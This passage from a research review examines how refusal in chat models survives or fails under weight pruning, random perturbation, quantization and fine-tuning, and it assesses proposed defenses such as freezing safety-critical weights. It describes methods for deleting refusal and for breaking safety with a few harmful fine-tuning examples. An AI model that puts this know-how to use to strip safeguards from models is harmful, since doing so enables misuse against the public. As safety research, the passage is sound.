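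Deleting refusal has the opposite effect, leaving models that write harmful answers fluently but explain harm less well. After one such deletion, the 14B Qwen judged a request about pirating software harmful on the grounds that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* points to a similar separation without deleting any weights. It describes one direction in a model's internal activity for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm.

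### Few weights, spread over many layers

Orgad and colleagues also tested how widely the weights for each behavior are spread across layers. They deleted the selected weights only within a run of consecutive layers and looked for the shortest run that had the full effect. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11 to 16% of each model's depth. Harmful answers required far more layers. In Llama, a run of half the layers had the full effect, but none of the quarter-length runs they tried within it did. In the two Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough. The few weights a behavior depends on can therefore be spread across much of the model.

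Using another method, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, traced harmful generation to a different location, the MLPs of late layers, in six models of one to seven billion weights. They used pairs of requests that differed in a few words, one harmful and one harmless. They ran the model on the harmful request while replacing one component's activity with its activity from the harmless run, and measured how far the next-word prediction moved toward the harmless one. Replacing the activity of late MLPs moved the prediction most, while replacing that of most attention blocks had almost no effect.

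The next word after a harmful request often begins a refusal, so this measure may reflect the choice between refusing and complying more than the writing of a harmful answer. The two results therefore need not conflict. Ganguli and Moraffah also found no significant effect from replacing small blocks of neurons one at a time. They conclude that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful generation, but these replacements would also have no significant effect if the mechanism were spread over many neurons.

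### Side effects and recovery

Pruning had a considerable side effect that the standard benchmarks did not detect. Orgad and colleagues generated harmless questions about financial advice, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those for help with insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% after. The Qwen models still answered about nine in ten at length, but after pruning the 14B model apologized in 73% of its responses and the 32B model in 46%. Neither had apologized before. Pruning seems to affect how models respond to whole subjects that border on harm, as well as to harmful requests.

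Pruning also does not erase what the model knows. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the harmful answers, though Orgad and colleagues found that many of them looked harmful but had little usable content. Asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned model listed detailed features, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored the two responses 0.95 and 0.81. A second judge, which rated from 1 to 10 how much each answer would help someone with bad intentions, gave the unpruned models a median of 9 and the pruned models lower scores overall. This short training leaves open how well a pruned model would resist fine-tuning on more data.

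### Why another method deletes thousands of times more

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) also tried to remove the source of harmful answers, by deleting up to about 3% of all weights. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its work alone. They adapted the Wanda score to count only the inputs a weight receives while the model is writing its response. They then divided each weight's score on unsafe responses by its score on safe ones to find the weights that are disproportionately active in unsafe responses. At each step they chose one matrix, deleted 10% of its weights, and scored the model again, stopping when they reached the 3% limit.

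In the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, while a rating of general helpfulness fell from 8.1 to 7.1 out of 10. Deleting 3% uniformly in a single pass left 11.2% of responses unsafe and lowered the helpfulness rating to 2.7. Deleting 10% of a matrix per step worked better than deleting 1%, 15% or 20%. All the deletions were in the attention output matrices and the second matrices of the MLPs, the same two kinds that stood out when Karamat and Chamon deleted refusal.

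The 3% and the 0.0005% differ by a factor of 6,000, but neither is an estimate of the smallest sufficient cut. Si and colleagues fixed the 3% limit in advance, and their procedure removes a tenth of a matrix at a time, so it can't make very fine cuts. Their score also lacks a sign, so it identifies weights that are active during unsafe responses but not whether they promote or suppress those responses. The models also differ. Orgad and colleagues tested a later version of the same Mistral model, which they note had no explicit safety training. They could not cleanly separate its harmful answers from its general ability.

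The two groups may also have changed different behaviors. Si and colleagues measured safety mostly with refusal left in place. Pruning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%, but it also about doubled refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious, from 22.7% to 46.0%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the model refusing more readily while largely keeping its ability to write harmful answers. Jailbreak results give some support to this reading, since optimized suffixes still succeeded 17.5% of the time after pruning, down from 53.2%.

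The score used to choose weights probably also explains much of the gap in sparsity between refusal and harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal with Wei and colleagues' method, and separately by deleting only weights whose removal makes harmful answers more likely. Wei and colleagues' method deleted 2,600 times as many weights but was less effective. It reduced refusal of direct harmful requests to 11% in Llama and 19% in the 14B Qwen, compared with 6% and 4% for the other method. Both refusing and producing harmful answers can depend on a tiny share of the weights, so sparsity alone is poor evidence that safety training is unusually shallow.

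## Random changes to the weights and the safety basin

Pruning experiments change a few weights chosen for their effect on one behavior, whereas random perturbation changes every weight slightly. Peng and colleagues found that a model keeps refusing harmful requests when random perturbation moves its weights a considerable distance from their original values, but that refusal fails abruptly beyond that distance.

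### Measuring refusal along a random direction

Peng and colleagues start by drawing a random number for every weight from a normal distribution, or bell curve. Together these numbers make up a direction d, which they rescale in each layer i:

d̂_i = ‖θ_i‖ · d_i / ‖d_i‖

Here θ_i is the layer's weights and ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length. In every layer, the rescaled direction has the same length as the weights, so changing the weights to θ + αd̂ moves each layer by a fraction α of its length. At α = 0.1, a layer of length 50 moves by 5 and a layer of length 200 moves by 20.

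They moved each model's weights along the direction and its opposite in 20 steps. At each step, they sent the model 80 AdvBench requests and counted the responses that contained no refusal phrase. Each model always output its most probable next word, so any change in its answers came from the change in its weights.

The four models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built from the pretrained Llama 2. All four curves have a flat floor, where the ASR stays close to that of the unmodified model, and then rise almost vertically. The depth and width of the floor differ between models, and the 13B version of Llama 2 had a wider floor than the 7B version. The same shape appeared with two random directions at once, with a judge model in place of the phrase search, and with a second set of requests covering 11 prohibited uses.

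*AsFT* (2025), a paper on safer fine-tuning, formally defines the basin as the set of points (α, β) in one two-dimensional slice, within fixed limits, where the ASR stays at or below a chosen threshold. The basin's size therefore depends on the threshold and on which two directions the researcher drew.

### Beyond the edge

The phrase search counts gibberish as compliance, so the steep edge could simply mark the point where the model breaks down. Peng and colleagues checked this in Llama-2-7B-chat by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, on 80 ordinary prompts. Perplexity stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction, including at distances where the ASR was already high. They also printed sample answers from five points along one direction:

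| α | Simple arithmetic problem | Request for a harmful tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| −0.25 | Correct | Complies |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Incoherent | Incoherent |

At −0.25 the model could still do arithmetic and write fluently, but it no longer refused. At 0.25 it still refused but got a simple problem wrong. Two prompts are weak evidence, but they show that a model doesn't always lose refusal before other abilities. The compliant answer was harmful mostly in form, since its printed opening is a vague list with nothing usable in it. A judge that scores useful content might have rated it low.

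Random changes to the weights can even make a model safer. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts that earlier attacks had produced specifically against Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna, and found that slightly perturbing the weights made many of these prompts fail. The Llama 2 result comes from only six prompts, four of which worked on the unmodified model. They point out that an attacker could respond by optimizing a prompt against several perturbed copies at once.

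### VISAGE

VISAGE, the score with which Peng and colleagues hoped to estimate fine-tuning risk in advance, reduces a curve to one number:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform on (−a, a), subject to S < S_max

S(α) is the ASR at distance α, S_max is the highest possible ASR (100), and a is 0.5. The difference S_max − S(α) is the safety margin, so higher scores are better. The final score is the mean over three random directions, which gave nearly the same result as eight.

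Take a made-up curve of five points:

| α | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 100 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Margin | 0 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 0 |

The average margin over all five points is 270/5 = 54. Read literally, the condition S < S_max excludes the two points where the ASR is 100, and the average over the other three is 270/3 = 90. The paper supports both readings, since it describes VISAGE in one place as an average over all sampled models and in another as an average depth within the basin.

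The published scores fit the second reading better. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3, although its output became incoherent beyond |α| = 0.4 in the direction tested for fluency. If the ASR is 100 beyond that point, a fifth of the range contributes nothing, and a plain average could not exceed 80. On the second reading, the VISAGE score hardly depends on width, because a basin half as wide but equally deep gets about the same score. Peng and colleagues list width as something for future metrics to capture.

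The score also depends on the system prompt:

| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

The older Mistral model scores 53 points lower without the system prompt, even though its weights are the same. Without a system prompt, Vicuna's unmodified weights were at a local peak of the ASR curve, so some nearby models were safer than the original. A basin therefore depends on both the weights and the prompt. Small differences between models' scores are also unreliable. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 73.3 in one of the paper's tables and 77.4 in another, a larger difference than the one between Llama 2 and the newer Mistral.

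Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) used VISAGE over the same range of α to compare ways of repairing a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The best method scored only 56.1, even though its ASR was close to zero at the center. A plain average could easily give such a score, but an average depth would do so only if ASR rose well before the basin's edge.

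### Counting the safe directions

Because a few random directions could be unrepresentative, Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled random directions and counted how many left the AdvBench safety score completely unchanged, a stricter requirement than their definition of a σ-basin, which allows a small tolerance τ. They then used the standard Clopper-Pearson bound to calculate a lower limit on the true share of such directions.

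The lower limit depends heavily on the number of samples. If ten directions out of ten pass, the formula gives a lower limit of only 59% at 99% confidence. With the 100,000 samples that Chen and colleagues used, about 90,300 passes are enough to establish that the true share exceeds 90%. They report a share above 90% at σ = 0.01, where σ is the typical size of the noise added to each weight, and above 65% at σ = 0.02.

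The noise scale at which this result holds is less certain than its confidence level. The paper tabulates scores along only one direction, where safety stays perfectly constant only up to 0.001, and it mentions noise of up to 0.003 when describing the test. It also includes sample refusals at 0.01, all in response to the same request. Every noisy copy of the model refused, though the wording varied and one copy offered to discuss cybersecurity instead.

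### A wide basin and a tiny guarantee

Counting random directions gives little information about the rare ones that destroy refusal. Chen and colleagues use a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where p is the average safety under noise of scale σ and d is the length of the move. For Qwen2.5-7B, with σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the guarantee falls to Φ(0) = 0.5 when d is 1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0038.

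| Length of the move | Guaranteed average safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The noise has a length of about σ√n for n weights. With σ = 0.003 and 7.6 billion weights, this is 0.003 × 87,000, or about 260, which is about 68,000 times the length of the move that lowers the guarantee to one half.

The gap arises because a random change to the weights moves them very little in any one direction. Suppose a flat boundary near the model's weights separates all safe models from all unsafe ones. A random change of length 260 typically moves the weights only 0.003 toward or away from this boundary. If the boundary is 0.0038 away, the random change crosses it one time in ten, and the measured safety is 0.9. If the weights are first moved 0.0038 toward the boundary, they lie on it. Random changes then make the model unsafe half the time,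 so the average safety is 0.5, exactly what the formula gives.

A noise test result of 0.9 doesn't distinguish this model from one that could withstand much longer moves in every direction. The theorem has to hold for both, so its guarantee can extend only as far as the more fragile model can withstand. Adding weights to the model makes the noise vector longer but doesn't improve the guarantee, because the formula depends on σ and not on the number of weights, n.

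Better measurements would help only modestly. With p = 0.99, the guarantee falls to one half at a distance of 0.0070. An appendix to the paper gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003. If that is correct, the distance with p = 0.9 would be 0.038. A guarantee against a move of length 1 would require p to stay at 0.9 under noise of 0.78 per weight, but noise of 0.006 already reduces this model's coding score to zero.

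The guarantee also applies to the average over noisy copies, not to the altered model itself. It helps only if whoever runs the model adds fresh noise to the weights, and someone who has downloaded and altered them has no reason to do that.

### Training with noise

Because the guarantee grows in proportion to σ, Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin during pretraining. Their method adds random noise of size 0.01 to the weights, computes the gradient for the noisy model, and uses it to update the original weights, whereas ordinary training computes the gradient at the original weights. This favors weights that still predict text well after small changes.

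The test compared noise training with ordinary training on a GPT-2-style model with 127 million weights. After 40,000 training steps, the noise-trained model had a slightly higher loss than the ordinary one, 3.11 against 3.05. But under noise of 0.035 per weight, its loss rose only to 3.52, while the ordinary model's reached 7.41. The noise-trained model also forgot less during fine-tuning. After the longest fine-tuning move on ordinary web text, its loss on the original training text was 6.69, compared with 8.53 for the ordinary model.

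Those fine-tuning moves were about a hundred times shorter than the noise. This is a problem for the paper's argument that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from well-meant fine-tuning, because fine-tuning did far more damage than noise of the same length. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about refusal, since the model was small, had no safety training, and was scored on text prediction. Chen and colleagues did not test whether noise during training would widen the safety basin of a large chat model, and they leave training at the 7B scale to future work.

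### Compression as an undirected change

Compressing a model changes its weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so at 4 bits each weight takes one of sixteen values within its group. Pruning for speed deletes the parts that seem to contribute least. Neither method makes truly random changes, because the rounding errors and deletions depend on the weights, but nobody chooses these changes for their effect on safety.

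These changes can be roughly compared with α by expressing them as fractions of a matrix's length. If weights follow a bell curve, simple 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 moves a matrix by about 0.09, and deleting the smallest 20% of its weights moves it by about 0.07. Both are well short of the 0.25 at which Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing in the printed example. Deleting a random share f of the weights moves a matrix by √f, so Wei and colleagues' random deletion of 10%, which hurt both refusal and accuracy, was a move of about 0.32.

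Many 4-bit models are less safe than this estimate predicts, since it places them well within the floor of the basin. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models of up to about seven billion weights. Eleven combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. In seven of those eleven, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or improved.

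| Model | Method | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The storage method mattered more than the number of bits. In GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers, the 5- to 8-bit versions and the common 4-bit version, Q4_K_M, each changed the refusal rate by less than three points, according to a judge model. The largest change at 2 bits was 16 points.

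Kadadekar also looked for a cause inside the networks. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was true both in the versions that kept refusing and in those that stopped, so the extra error doesn't explain which versions fail.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested the basin idea more directly by comparing real rounding errors with random changes of the same size. Rounding to 4 bits shifted two of the three chat models studied, which had three to four billion weights each, in opposite directions. When given the opening of a compliant reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. On 400 jailbreak prompts with no supplied opening, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0%. It also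 refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at spotting harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift.

Kaya made six copies of each of the two models that shifted, shuffling the real rounding errors within small groups of weights in three copies and replacing them with Gaussian noise of equal norm in the other three. The average shift from these artificial errors was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. Scaling the real error up or down changed compliance almost in proportion, and reversing its sign reversed the estimated shift.

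These results show that the basin's floor is flat only on average. Peng and colleagues used plain harmful requests, which the unmodified models almost always refuse, so a slight weakening of refusal would not show. Kaya's prompts put the models close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where random changes to the weights do affect compliance. Some directions raise it and others lower it, which is why the average is flat. The six artificial errors shifted Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The real shift from 4-bit rounding, −10.3 points, is large but not extraordinary, at about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean of the six. The rounding may therefore be equivalent to a random change that happened to have a large effect. That would also help explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by 23 points, while Kaya found no significant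 change with AWQ in the same model, though on different prompts and with a different conversion.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantization, random weight noise and activation noise each raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and that stronger disturbances did more damage. Rounding the activations to 4 bits along with the weights was among the more harmful changes. Larger disturbances reach the edge of the safety basin, where changes in nearly every direction reduce refusal.

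Pruning for speed often takes models that far. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, used a method that selects which input channels to skip for each batch of prompts. They pruned only the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices, the two kinds that stood out when other groups deleted refusal on purpose. Taking the unpruned model's behavior as the standard, they measured how often the pruned model accepted prompts that it should have refused:

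| Model | 15% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 29% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 6% | 17% |

Removing a random 15% or 30% of channels would move those matrices by about 0.39 or 0.55 of their length, near or past the edge of the basins that Peng and colleagues plotted. The actual moves were probably shorter, because the method removes the channels that contribute least. Patel and colleagues ran no benchmark of general ability, so the model may have lost some refusals because it had become worse at everything. When they kept some channels that are especially active on harmful prompts, the error rates at 30% pruning fell to 25% and 9%.

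Deleting only the smallest weights moves the model a much shorter distance in weight space, but it may still weaken refusal in small models. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the smallest 10% or 20% of weights destabilized safety training, though the effects did not grow steadily with the amount removed. The paper attributes this to alignment training relying on small weights, which this kind of pruning deletes first. If so, the change is small but not random, and measuring the basin with random noise would not reveal the risk.

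## Fine-tuning and other directed changes to the weights

A chat model can keep refusing harmful requests after a random change to every weight, yet stop refusing after fine-tuning on ten examples. Both can happen because refusal depends on how far the weights move in certain directions, and the total distance they move predicts this poorly.

Noise with a total length of about 250 moves Qwen2.5-7B's weights about 0.003 along any given direction. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned this model briefly on harmful AdvBench examples, which moved the weights 0.071, about 1/3,500 as far as the noise did. If that change lay entirely along a single damaging direction, it would still have moved the weights 24 times as far in that direction as the noise did.

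Even if refusal depends on many directions instead of one, a random step would mostly miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that a random step in n dimensions puts only about d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d perpendicular directions. Suppose refusal depended on a million directions out of seven billion. Noise 250 units long would then move the weights only about 3 units along those directions. A fine-tuning run 3 units long could do the same if all its movement were along them. Fine-tuning can concentrate its movement in this way because the training data determine its direction.

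### The cliff and three fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues searched for worst-case directions in the weights of chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Along these directions, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety had all failed completely at the first plotted step, so their curves coincide.

The plot can't show how close the cliff is to the original model, or whether safety drops before mathematics does. If the steps were as far apart as in the paper's table for a random direction, the first one was about 44 units from the original model. That is roughly 600 times as far as the AdvBench run moved the weights, and safety and mathematics could drop at very different distances within that gap without the plot showing it.

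Real fine-tuning falls between the random and the worst case. Chen and colleagues took the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original as a direction, then stretched it to the length of the random changes. They compared three such directions in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Fine-tuning | Safety | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Benign: Alibaba's own further-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Wide basin, much like a random direction | Much like a random direction |
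| Ordinary: one pass through Alpaca | Narrower basin, steeper walls | Narrower basin, steeper walls |
| Adversarial: a few steps on AdvBench | Rapid collapse | Much like a random direction |

The adversarial run shows that changing the weights in a particular direction can damage safety alone. The model quickly learned to begin its answers with a stock phrase of agreement, while its scores on the other benchmarks stayed about the same.

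Betley and colleagues had found that a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared the gradient direction for that flawed code with the one for correct code. The safety basin was much narrower along the flawed-code direction, while the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide along both.

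They also measured how far various kinds of training move the weights:

| Change to the Qwen2.5-7B chat model | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the basin's stated size | 251 |
| To Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Back to the pretrained model | 26 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin, but a change to the weights can be much shorter than the basin's radius and still remove much of the model's safety. The pretrained model lies only a tenth of the basin's radius from the chat model, yet Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 72.4% for it on HarmBench, compared with 32.0% for the chat model.

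When Peng and colleagues moved the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat in a straight line toward those of its pretrained version, safety stayed the same within a region around the chat model. This safety basin extends some distance even in directions that eventually lead to an unsafe model.

### A path out of the basin

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five passes, saving the weights after each pass to track how the model moved. A plot along random directions would have missed nearly all of this movement, so they plotted the saved models along the line from the starting weights to the final ones. Each pass moved the model farther from its starting point, and it ended outside the safety basin, with an attack success rate of 95.4% on 520 requests.

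Some of this picture follows from how the plot is drawn. The final model has to lie at the far end of the line because the line is drawn through it, and outside the basin because it no longer refuses. The plot also shows the basin's edge only in the plane that contains this path. The edge could be far closer there than in a random direction, which would explain why a short fine-tuning run can cross it.

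In a second run, Peng and colleagues combined 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones and trained for ten passes. The resulting model stayed inside the basin, with an ASR of 0.2%, the same as before fine-tuning. The same mixture left Vicuna's ASR at about 1%. The mixed run used twice as many examples and twice as many passes as the purely harmful run, so the amount of training can't explain why the harmful run broke refusal. The safe examples evidently changed the direction the weights moved.

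This remedy requires the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could add safe examples to every customer's data, but someone who has downloaded the weights and wants a model that complies would leave them out. The test also used equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, and its requests were plain, with no jailbreaks.

### Freezing the safety-critical weights

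Another possible defense is to prevent fine-tuning from changing the weights that matter most for refusal. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, which used harmless Alpaca instructions, shows how quickly this protection fades as the number of examples grows. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
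| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or 100 examples, freezing almost half the network made no difference.

Qi and colleagues had much better results with a method they call Safety Preserving Adaptation. They trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores and froze everything else. They fine-tuned three chat models separately on school mathematics, sorting news stories by topic, and medical questions. As a control, they trained a random 10% of the weights on the same tasks. They tested safety on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics. The ranges cover the three tasks:

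| Model and test | ASR before | Random 10% trained | Lowest-scoring 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | 15.0% | 24.1–26.1% | 15.6–16.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, WildJailbreak | 30.5% | 46.2–47.1% | 32.2–32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 32.0% | 41.2–43.4% | 32.6–33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak | 58.0% | 73.9–75.8% | 59.8–60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 13.0% | 21.8–23.7% | 13.1–14.1% |
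| Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak | 36.0% | 51.3–52.8% | 37.8–37.9% |

ASR rose by up to 1.1 points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 on WildJailbreak, so the loss of safety slightly exceeded the 1% limit given in their summary. The protection is still substantial, and it barely hindered learning. Llama's accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 71.1% to 78.0%, compared with 77.8% for the random control.

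Freezing worked much better here despite more training. Qi and colleagues used up to 4,000 examples and about 1,000 updates, whereas Wei and colleagues used at most 100 examples. The studies differed more in which weights could change. Even in Wei and colleagues' strictest test, a third of the weights could change, including many with middling safety scores. Qi and colleagues left only the least important tenth free. In their control, freezing a random 90% of the weights did not preserve safety, so choosing the right weights was essential.

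The training data probably matter too. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to carry out any instruction, which conflicts with refusal more directly than learning to sort news stories does. Consistent with this, the damage without protection was much smaller in Qi and colleagues' experiments, around 10 points on HarmBench. But their control also had 90% of its weights frozen, and they didn't report a run with every weight free. Wei and colleagues' phrase search is also a looser test of compliance than Qi and colleagues' GPT-4o rating.

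Neither group tested freezing weights against harmful training examples, so their results concern accidental damage by well-meaning users. The more favorable result covers only narrow tasks. A freeze restricts only users who choose to keep it or who train through a service that enforces it.

### Why harmless training might drift toward sensitive directions

Harmless data shouldn't push the weights toward the directions that matter for refusal, or so one might expect. Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how it could happen anyway. For a small change Δθ, they approximate the loss of safety as

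½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how sharply the model's probabilities for safe answers respond to movement in each direction. If F is large in only a few directions, almost all the damage comes from movement along those.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

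−t g + (t²/2) H g.

If the initial gradient g is perpendicular to every sensitive direction, the first term does no harm. But the gradient turns as training proceeds, so the second term can still point into the sensitive directions. Movement along them then grows with t². Damage grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If g had a sizable sensitive component, damage would grow with t², and doubling the training time would multiply it by four. Damage from harmless data should therefore be very small at first and then grow quickly, which would look like a sudden failure.

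This would also explain why some protections wear off. Removing the sensitive part of the gradient once, at the start, does not prevent later gradients from turning back toward the sensitive directions.

Springer and colleagues call the resulting damage "structurally inevitable", but that holds only under their assumptions, including that the training path bends toward the sensitive directions. They did not measure this bend in a real model because it would take too much computation. The t⁴ law also applies only to early training.

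Their experiments test other parts of the account. They estimated F for two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found that a few directions dominate. But they used 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions. If each answer supplied one gradient, the estimate could have at most 100 nonzero directions for any model, so some of the concentration would come from the small sample. They also cite earlier work that found the same concentration in neural networks generally, which suggests it isn't specific to safety.

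They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated how strongly each finished weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced overlaps similar to those from openly harmful data, and ordinary tasks produced much lower ones. However, a selected set of 100 Alpaca instructions was among the datasets that damaged safety most, yet its overlap did not stand out from that of ordinary data. The relationship also did not hold with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. Because the score is calculated from the finished weight change, it can identify a damaged model without harmful test prompts, but it can't predict the damage before training.

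*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the same geometry differently. It reports that alignment training makes the safety landscape flatter than in the baseline model, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness in late MLP layers. On this account, the model still represents safety-relevant information, but that information no longer controls whether it refuses. The paper also finds that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset are enough to break safety, but that safety can collapse without them. It therefore disputes the view that such examples are what does the damage.

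A landscape can become flatter overall while its remaining sharpness stays concentrated in a few directions, so the two papers' findings aren't strictly incompatible. But Springer and colleagues place the weakness in the aligned model before any fine-tuning, whereas *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes a weakness that fine-tuning itself creates. Measuring F repeatedly during one fine-tuning run, with the same model and method, would help decide between the two accounts.

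### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Several proposed defenses assume that safety occupies its own set of directions, or subspace, which fine-tuning could be made to avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the strongest directions in the difference. They did the same for models they had trained specifically on safe answers. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should involve them more than useful fine-tuning does.

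Updates from mathematics problems and updates from harmful answers had the same share of their squared length in the candidate directions. Keeping only that part of an update preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, but this held for mathematical skill as well as harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model learns easily in these directions, whatever it is learning.

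They also tried to filter an update learned from data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the candidate directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy, and keeping only those directions did not cleanly separate the two either. In Qwen2.5-3B, the full update raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.73 and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the strongest half of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.65 and a harmfulness of 1.69, which removed two-thirds of the accuracy gain and somewhat more than half of the increase in harmfulness. Tests on individual layers, and on a model safety-trained only with DPO, led to the same conclusion.

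The researchers also looked for a safety subspace by comparing the main directions of different weight updates. Harmful updates overlapped more with useful updates than with alignment updates. In the models' internal activity, two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics prompts. This last result is weaker evidence, because two sets of activity can share nearly all their directions and still differ clearly along one. Other groups have found that simple classifiers and single directions separate harmful from harmless requests well.

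These results are compatible with the finding that deleting about 3% of the weights can end refusal. Wei and colleagues also found that the strongest safety directions served general ability, and they isolated safety only after subtracting whatever general ability depended on. Ponkshe and colleagues' test doesn't include that step. It also used larger subspaces. The smallest contained 1% of the available directions, which is dozens in a large matrix, while the successful low-rank edit removed at most six per matrix. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that there might be safety directions that the alignment update can't reveal. Their result is evidence against one way of finding a safety subspace and against defenses built on it, but it doesn't settle whether refusal depends on a few weights.

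*AsFT* is harder to reconcile with the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, who would expect preserving safety to reduce learning proportionately. It keeps fine-tuning updates close to an alignment direction and reports both less harmful output and higher task accuracy than competing methods. It also describes the safety basin as narrow, although Peng and colleagues found broad ones. Both descriptions can be right because the basin's width depends on the direction in which the weights change.

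Findings on how much task performance is lost may differ because the methods intervene at different times. Ponkshe and colleagues remove part of the result after training, which discards whatever the model had learned there. *AsFT* applies its constraint during training, as Qi and colleagues do when they freeze weights. A model with billions of weights can usually learn a task in many ways, so if it can't use one set of directions, it can often learn the same thing through others.

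## The same tests applied to capabilities

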